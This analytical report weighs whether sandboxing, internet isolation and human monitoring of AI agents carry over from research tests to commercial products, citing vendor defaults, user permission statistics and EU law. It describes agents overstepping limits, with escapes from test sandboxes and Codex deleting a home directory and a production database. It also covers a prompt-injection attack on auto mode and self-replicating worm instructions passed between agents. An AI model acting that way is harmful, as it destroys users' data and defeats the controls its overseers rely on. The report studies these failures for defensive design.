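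That is no longer true. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a service, still in beta, that gives developers a fresh Linux container for each session. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a managed Linux sandbox, and AWS has its microVMs. Ansari's paper appeared in September 2026 but relied on vendor documents saved on 22 May, and it examined AWS in less detail than the others. The conclusion may have been too strong even in May, since Ansari's entry for Google lists usage limits for a sandbox that executes code.

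Customers still have to choose the settings, and the defaults differ. Google's sandbox has no outside network access until the customer lists the permitted domains, and its tokens for stored files cover only the folders the customer has specified. But the sandbox lasts seven days after its last use, and several agents can share one if the customer gives them the same identifier, so files left by one agent could affect another. Anthropic gives each session a separate sandbox, but the agent's shell commands run without approval by default, whether the customer has chosen limited or almost unrestricted internet access.

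A provider can also change a customer's limits. In Anthropic's limited mode, one setting gives the agent access to a list of package libraries and code-hosting sites, including GitHub. Anthropic maintains the list and can change it, so the agent may gain or lose access to a site without the customer doing anything. A company that wants a fixed list has to leave this setting off and name each site itself, but then it cannot use Anthropic's option for installing packages in advance.

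The comparison also covered stopping an AI system, and Ansari found only partial procedures for this at the four vendors, mostly for suspending a customer's access or retiring a model. These are poorly suited to stopping one bad agent, because suspending the account would also stop all the customer's other agents. A deployer therefore needs a way to end a single session, and someone with the authority to use it.

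Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a deployer that has a state's resources and wants to defeat them. Few businesses want to defeat them, but ordinary deployers often control the same settings and may loosen them to get work done.

### How users loosen the limits

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

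Many of these rules removed most of the protection. About 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing a programming language such as Python, which can do nearly everything a shell command can. The wording leaves unclear whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those who had written rules. If they refer to all users, about 48% of users had a rule this broad, which would be almost everyone who had written one. If they refer only to those who had written rules, the share of all users was about 24%.

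Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The 62% includes people who did this only once, perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% is more worrying because it measures how often people start work with prompts bypassed.

But these figures show how often people remove prompts, not how often they remove containment. They combine bypassing prompts inside a disposable container, which is reasonable, with bypassing them on a laptop that holds the password to a live database, which is reckless.

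There is little independent evidence. Most respondents to Prasakis's informal survey were not using a sandbox, so many of the sessions without prompts may also have run without one. The survey's results cannot be generalized to all deployers.

Auto mode undoes some of this loosening by suspending the broadest rules. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### What people gain by loosening them

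Users often have a good reason to remove approval prompts. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished changes in the morning. If an agent stopped for approval at 2 a.m., it would do nothing until someone arrived. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely, and Gusto adopted auto mode to prevent that.

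The main benefit Anthropic reports is that business users of auto mode make 25% more code changes, but these users may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic doesn't explain how it got the figure, and a count of changes doesn't measure their size, their quality or the time colleagues spend reviewing them. A team that used to submit 100 changes a week would now submit 125. If its reviewers had no extra time, each change would get a fifth less attention, so saving time on prompts would weaken a later check.

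Even a much smaller gain could persuade people to skip prompts. Suppose skipping them saves a developer half an hour a day. At $100 an hour and 220 working days, that is worth $11,000 a year. If it also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 million loss, the expected cost is only $1,000 a year. A large company might reasonably accept this, but a small one that could not survive the loss should first limit the damage an agent can do.

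The person who decides may not bear that loss. A developer notices every interruption, while a rare disaster mostly harms the employer and its customers. Providers also have an interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it makes the company's models more practical to leave running for hours, and longer runs generally mean more use of the product. That doesn't make auto mode unsafe, and it did far better in tests than human reviewers. But a deployer shouldn't assume that the provider's preferred number of interruptions suits its own work.

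### Law, guidance and promises

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its human oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They would not usually cover an ordinary coding assistant. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider builds in the necessary measures, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both.

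Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if a risk arises.

A company can be a provider in the legal sense without having trained a model. The definition reproduced in an annotated copy of *Article 14* includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. A recruitment firm that builds a candidate-ranking agent on Claude may therefore have to design the oversight as well as carry it out.

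Neither article requires a sandbox or continuous human monitoring. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so constant monitoring might be appropriate for one system and excessive for another. The Act comes closest to containment in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties itself. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system itself cannot override. A sandbox or a read-only database login could meet that description.

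These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

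Official guidance is more specific about technical measures, but companies are free to ignore it. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in 2024. It recommends hardened containers or virtual machines, network monitoring and firewall allowlists, though it was written before most of today's commercial agents existed. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, deals with agents directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance and decide which steps need a person's approval. Australia's November guidance covers only test environments.

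Voluntary commitments depend on the companies that make them. In July 2023, seven American AI companies made commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The commitments did not include sandboxing customers' agents or having people watch them continuously.

### Deployers without security staff

If an online shop with eight employees and no security specialist ran its own sandbox for Claude, it would take on all nine responsibilities that Anthropic assigns to such customers. With a hosted product, it would mainly have to decide which folders, accounts and websites the agent may use. The provider's sandbox is harder to inspect, but the shop has nobody who could inspect it, so the hosted product is probably safer.

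The shop would still need someone to oversee the agent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, but a chart doesn't show whether anyone can recognise a problem or stop the agent. A more useful document would be a short note naming who receives alerts, what they can switch off and who covers for them during holidays.

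Safe defaults help most when customers never change the settings. Google's closed network protects customers who have never thought about egress, whereas AWS leaves customers to replace its development permissions themselves. Safe defaults can also go to the customers who need them least. Cowork blocks network access by default for Enterprise organisations, which are more likely than small firms to employ security staff.

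Providers can also change a default at short notice. Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, and the change reached smaller plans a week later. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Judging by Anthropic's tests, most small firms are better off with the new default than with manual approval. But a firm that had deliberately chosen manual approval needed to notice the announcement to keep it, unless it had already set its own default.

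Users loosen a default when it gets in their way, as the Claude Code figures show. An administrator's lock lasts longer because employees cannot remove it. In Claude Code, administrators can lock the permission mode for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. In Cowork's cloud sessions, they can set the network policy, prevent members from working without approval prompts, and turn off the lasting "always allow" option so that each call needing permission requires a new approval.

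That last setting may do more harm than good if it produces dozens of extra prompts a day, because people give each one less attention. Locking the network policy or the sandbox mode takes much less attention, so a small firm would do well to start there. It could then require approval for the few actions it cannot undo, such as issuing refunds.

Some restrictions are impractical for a small firm. To block local tool servers in Anthropic's desktop app, a company needs software that manages its employees' computers remotely, and many small firms have none. Restrictions on the company's account also don't apply when an employee opens the same files with a personal subscription. OpenAI prevents this on its own machines by forcing Codex to log in through the company's workspace. An eight-person firm whose staff use their own laptops can do little more than ask them not to use personal subscriptions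 for company files.

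## Which measures carry over to commercial use

The case for applying a research safeguard to a commercial agent rests on four premises:

1. The measure limits harm in research.
2. It does so because certain conditions hold there.
3. Those conditions also hold in commercial use, or someone can create them.
4. The safety gained is worth the usefulness and money lost.

If all four are true, a company should adopt the measure in full, as strictly as a careful tester would. If a condition is missing or the strict version costs too much, a modified version may still be worthwhile, such as an allowlist instead of a complete block on internet access. A measure does not carry over if every useful version prevents the agent from doing its job, or if no affordable version protects anyone.

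### What the measures achieved in research

Sandboxing has a fairly good record. In UK AISI's July test, the boundary around the host held even though the agents had an open internet connection. Sandboxing also helped a member of the public who, according to UK AISI, suspected the agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

Most of the evidence for internet isolation comes from tests that lacked it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and traced all four of its incidents to one partner's misconfigured environments. This suggests that the faulty environments mattered a great deal, although such a search can miss behaviour it was not designed to detect.

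Many security specialists blame the escape of OpenAI's agents on a sandbox that was not good enough, rather than on sandboxing itself. Several told Axios that such breakouts were nothing new and that the laboratories should have had the controls to see them in real time (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks that even a freely available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right harness.

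The failure of a weak sandbox is little evidence that a strong one would fail, but ordinary commercial sandboxes may also be weak. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. How well a sandbox protects therefore depends on its quality and the agent's hacking ability.

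Continuous human monitoring has the weakest record. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. The blogger Martin Alderson quotes this admission and comments that "detection is not containment". Human monitoring limits harm only when people take a warning seriously and act on it in time, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that they often don't.

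### Whether the conditions hold for customers

A sandbox protects best when it contains nothing valuable, the agent cannot alter the controls, and someone deletes the whole environment afterwards. Internet isolation works when people can supply everything the job needs in advance. Human monitoring requires the agent's actions to be few, slow and easy to understand.

Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach is the easiest of these conditions to recreate. Microsoft suggests asking whether an agent on any given platform can inspect, change or bypass the systems that issue its tools and credentials, and whether it can achieve a forbidden effect through a different tool. A company can ask a vendor both questions before buying.

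The fresh start that each test gets is harder to recreate. Commercial agents increasingly keep memories, project notes and working files between sessions. Anthropic warns that if someone plants an instruction in any of these, the agent loads it again every time it starts. A company could wipe everything after each job, but the agent would lose the preferences and past decisions that make it useful to a regular customer.

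A tool hosted on someone else's server can change after the customer has approved it. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered without the protocol revealing the change. A tester can freeze the software for the length of an experiment, but a company that runs an agent for years has to keep checking its tools. Trying a new tool on fake data first, as Anthropic recommends, will not reveal what the tool does after an update.

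The agent's use of real data is the condition that companies can change least. They can sometimes have the agent work on a copy and have a person approve the result before it replaces the original. This works well for source code and reasonably well for documents, but a payment or a server restart can't be done on a copy first.

### Whether tests are more dangerous than public products

One argument for stricter limits in research than in commercial use is that testers deliberately switch safeguards off. UK AISI wrote that its combination of open internet access and disabled cyber classifiers did not reflect how companies release models to the public. OpenAI made the same point about its models in the AISI and Irregular tests. The models behind the Hugging Face incident had even fewer protections, running without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and Auto-review that OpenAI uses in its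 products. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype.

The objection is right about hacking, because a customer's bookkeeping agent has no instructions to break into computers and is much less likely to attack a stranger's computer. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Public products can also add protection that tests leave out. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and found that simple measures cut how often the models reached outside by up to 96%. AISI's rate of about one bad run in 12 therefore doesn't carry over to commercial agents.

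However, public products have also caused serious harm unrelated to hacking. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Codex* page lists a July 2026 report that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory during a clean-up task. Another report describes the same model deleting an engineer's production database during local testing. Cyber classifiers would probably not have prevented either deletion.

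Customers switch safeguards off too. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or Auto-review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

Commercial agents also face more hostile content, because an agent that reads email or web pages all day will encounter text from people who would profit from misdirecting it. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. That figure is for one carefully built attack and is not a general failure rate, but the attack worked against a public product with its default check turned on. Rehberger recommends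 running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted outbound network access, monitoring them, and keeping home directories and cloud credentials out of their reach.

The number of runs also matters. AISI's test had ten bad runs, and a product with ten million sessions would have just as many even if its rate were about 80,000 times lower. Some faults may also appear only in commercial use because, Sheahan argues, laboratory tests cannot cover everything people do with a model.

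A single hacking test with the safeguards off is probably more dangerous to strangers than a single customer's session. But a popular product can do more damage across all its sessions, especially to its own users' data. Laboratories therefore have good reason to put their strongest sandboxes around hacking tests, but customers have at least as much reason to use a sandbox.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

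Anthropic's engineers limit the agent's environment first and shape the model's behaviour second. They reason that training and classifiers will sometimes fail, and that a fixed boundary still works when they do. They describe auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox and say it cannot replace the sandbox.

Microsoft also prefers fixed limits, but its Azure agent has to change live systems that cannot be sandboxed. Its engineers therefore place the controls on network access, credentials and authority outside the agent's reach, and want to reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. They object to requiring approval for every meaningful action because a person would then still be operating the system "one click at a time".

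Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that sandboxing can be enough. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) tries to judge between two views. Security engineers tend to say that laboratories only need to build and monitor their sandboxes properly. Alignment researchers tend to say that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get around any sandbox, so developers must make sure it does not want to cause harm.

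Green agrees with the security engineers about past containment. He thinks the laboratories have done it so badly that nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure were to blame. But he argues that even an excellent sandbox would be "only a very small part of the solution", because a useful agent needs a steady flow of information. He compares it to a prison with perfect walls and a gate that stays open to visitors and parcels. The walls help by forcing everything through the gate, but someone still has to inspect what passes through.

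People cannot read that much traffic, so another model has to read it. This model must be trustworthy and capable enough to understand what the agent is doing. Green regards this as the same problem again, because developers who do not know how to build a trustworthy agent would have to build a trustworthy model to monitor it.

Green's last argument, that a well-meaning agent can still obey the wrong person, applies most directly to commercial use. His example is Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which runs in a container, cannot read the user's credentials and has separate components that check its actions. Green admires the design but expects a worm to hit it eventually. The worm would be a message telling one person's agent to do something harmful and to forward the message to the next agent, which would do the same. No agent would need to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's researchers have shown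 that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, though Green knew of no case outside research.

Some controls work without an intelligent monitor. A payment system that blocks refunds above $50 will block them however intelligent the agent is, provided the agent cannot change the rule. Microsoft prefers this kind of enforcement to a model's judgement wherever possible. However, someone has to foresee the harm and write the rule. A rule can stop an agent from emailing strangers, but it is hard to write one that blocks an email carrying a worm to a colleague and still allows helpful ones.

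Green's conclusion is therefore most convincing for agents that exchange messages freely, and much less convincing for an agent whose only output is a file that a person examines. His phrase "very small part" also understates how well sandboxes protect against ordinary accidents. According to Sottiaux, most of the Codex deletions happened to users without a sandbox.

Green's view may become more convincing as agents become more capable. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers from the AI risk organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face incident and think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

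### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Krebs (2026), a security journalist, observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including email, calendar, files and chat. Isolating it fully would remove most of the reason to install it. But the owner can also choose something in between, as this example with invented figures shows:

- With full access, the assistant saves its owner $3,000 a year and carries an expected loss of $1,500, for a net benefit of $1,500.
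- With access to the calendar and two folders, it saves $2,400 and carries an expected loss of $200, for a net benefit of $2,200.
- With no access to accounts or personal files, it saves $300 and risks almost nothing, for a net benefit of about $300.

The partial restriction is the best choice here, but full access would be better if its expected loss were below $800.

Nobody can estimate these losses with much confidence, and that is a serious objection to any such calculation. The uncertainty matters less for measures that take little time or money. Limiting an assistant to two folders takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing on almost any estimate of the danger. Staffing one monitoring position around the clock costs about $437,000 a year at the rates assumed earlier, so a company would need good evidence of a large risk before paying for it.

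Microsoft expects better models to act without review more often, but within limits that remain in place, because a mistake can do as much damage even if mistakes are rarer. On this view, companies may need less human approval as models improve, but just as much containment.

A good sandbox can also offset part of its cost by saving developers time, if it lets them leave an agent running without approving each action.

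### Five commercial agents

The table applies the four premises to five kinds of agent. For human monitoring, "altered" means a person can still step in while the agent is working but sees only some of what it does.

| Agent | Sandboxing | Internet isolation | Continuous human watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in the cloud | Whole | Altered: install packages first, then close the connection or use an allowlist | Not at all: a person reviews the finished change |
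| Assistant on a personal computer | Altered: chosen folders only, with backups elsewhere | Altered: chosen sites and accounts | Altered: the user approves sending, deleting and paying |
| Agent that shops on the web | Whole for the browser, but no limit on purchases | Not at all while it compares live offers | Altered: the user confirms each purchase |
| Agent that repairs live infrastructure | Altered: encloses the agent's code but not the systems it repairs | Altered: only the systems it maintains and the services it needs | Altered: approval for serious changes, with staff on call |
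| Customer-service agent | Altered: a separate session for each customer | Whole: the company's own systems only | Altered: staff take over some conversations |

Cloud coding agents come closest to research conditions. They work on a copy of the project, so the company can make the sandbox as strict as in a test and delete it afterwards. Internet isolation usually has to be loosened because projects need packages, but it can carry over unchanged when the set-up script installs everything. Willison has helped release sandbox servers for developers who want to set up a similar arrangement themselves.

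Nobody needs to watch this type of agent, because its changes do nothing until someone accepts them. The danger comes once a person merges the code, because it then runs on the company's live systems, outside the agent's sandbox. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss defects that pass the available tests, so the company also needs its usual protections for new software, such as releasing a change to a few users first.

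The assistant on a personal computer needs real documents, so even a good sandbox leaves its working folder exposed. The user has to rely on read-only access and separate backups to protect that folder. Internet isolation has to allow access to the accounts the user wants the assistant to manage. Email is the riskiest of these because strangers can email instructions to the assistant, which can then send out the user's documents. Letting the assistant draft replies but not send them would remove much of that risk and block the easiest route for Green's worm.

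The owner is often at the computer, so human oversight is easy, but watching every step would take as long as doing the work. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask for approval before sending, permanently deleting or paying for something.

A provider can run the shopping agent's browser in a disposable sandbox on its own servers, away from the user's files. This protects the user's computer but does little to protect the user's money. The agent can't be isolated from the internet because it needs live sites for current prices and stock, and every site it visits belongs to someone who wants to make a sale. Once the user has chosen a product, the provider could restrict the agent to the shop that sells it for the payment.

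A spending limit protects the user of a shopping agent better than a network rule does. If the agent pays with a card number that works only once and for no more than $200, a malicious shop cannot take more than that. The user can also be asked to confirm each purchase, which is reasonable when the agent buys only a few things a week. The confirmation should show the seller, the item and the full price, because people easily approve extras they did not ask for when the request looks routine.

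A gym or shop also has to check that each request concerns the right customer's booking, whichever agent sends it, because the shopper's provider cannot do this for it. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, discusses a gym booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI treats sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach, as a separate control from authorisation, which limits what the agent may do there.

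The infrastructure agent's job is to change systems that customers depend on. Operators can run its code in a microVM, as Microsoft does, and limit its network access to the systems it maintains. Neither measure stops the agent from sending a wrong command to a server it is supposed to repair. The agent can rehearse a repair on a copy of the system, but the copy lacks the live traffic that often causes the fault.

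Having a person check every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Microsoft notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and can change its plan between any two of them. If an agent made 300 calls and each took 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take two and a half hours. If only ten of those calls changed something, checking just those ten would take five minutes. Approving only the plan would be even quicker, but everything the agent did after the approval would go unchecked.

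Checking changes one at a time can miss a dangerous series of them. Taking one of an online shop's ten servers out of service is routine, but taking out all ten in an hour would shut the shop down. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and added monitoring that checks where a whole sequence of actions is leading. An infrastructure agent needs similar monitoring and a person on call who can stop it.

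The customer-service agent has the least evidence, and the reasoning here relies on designs for other products. Internet isolation should carry over fully in most cases, because the agent needs the company's orders and policies but not the open web. Isolation does not stop attacks or data leaks through the conversation itself. A customer can type a malicious instruction, and the agent can reply with another customer's address.

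A separate sandbox for each conversation would not prevent that if every sandbox could query the whole customer database. The database has to release only the records of the customer who has logged in. Microsoft's rule that an agent may never widen the authority of the person it serves fits this case well. Customers should also be unable to add to any memory the agent uses with other customers.

With 3,000 conversations under way, one employee for every ten would mean 300 people, costing $15,000 an hour at the $50 rate used earlier. If the agent passed 1% of conversations to staff and each employee handled one at a time, 30 people would be enough, at $1,500 an hour. These employees would see the cases the agent flagged as difficult, but not the ones it confidently got wrong.

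Such a mistake can repeat across thousands of conversations before anyone complains. If each conversation lasts ten minutes, the agent handles 18,000 an hour. If it misread a policy and wrongly refunded $20 in 2% of them, the company would lose $7,200 an hour, although each refund would look normal and fall under a $50 limit. A cap on total refunds per hour would catch this if the company sets it a little above the usual amount and has someone ready to investigate when the agent reaches it.
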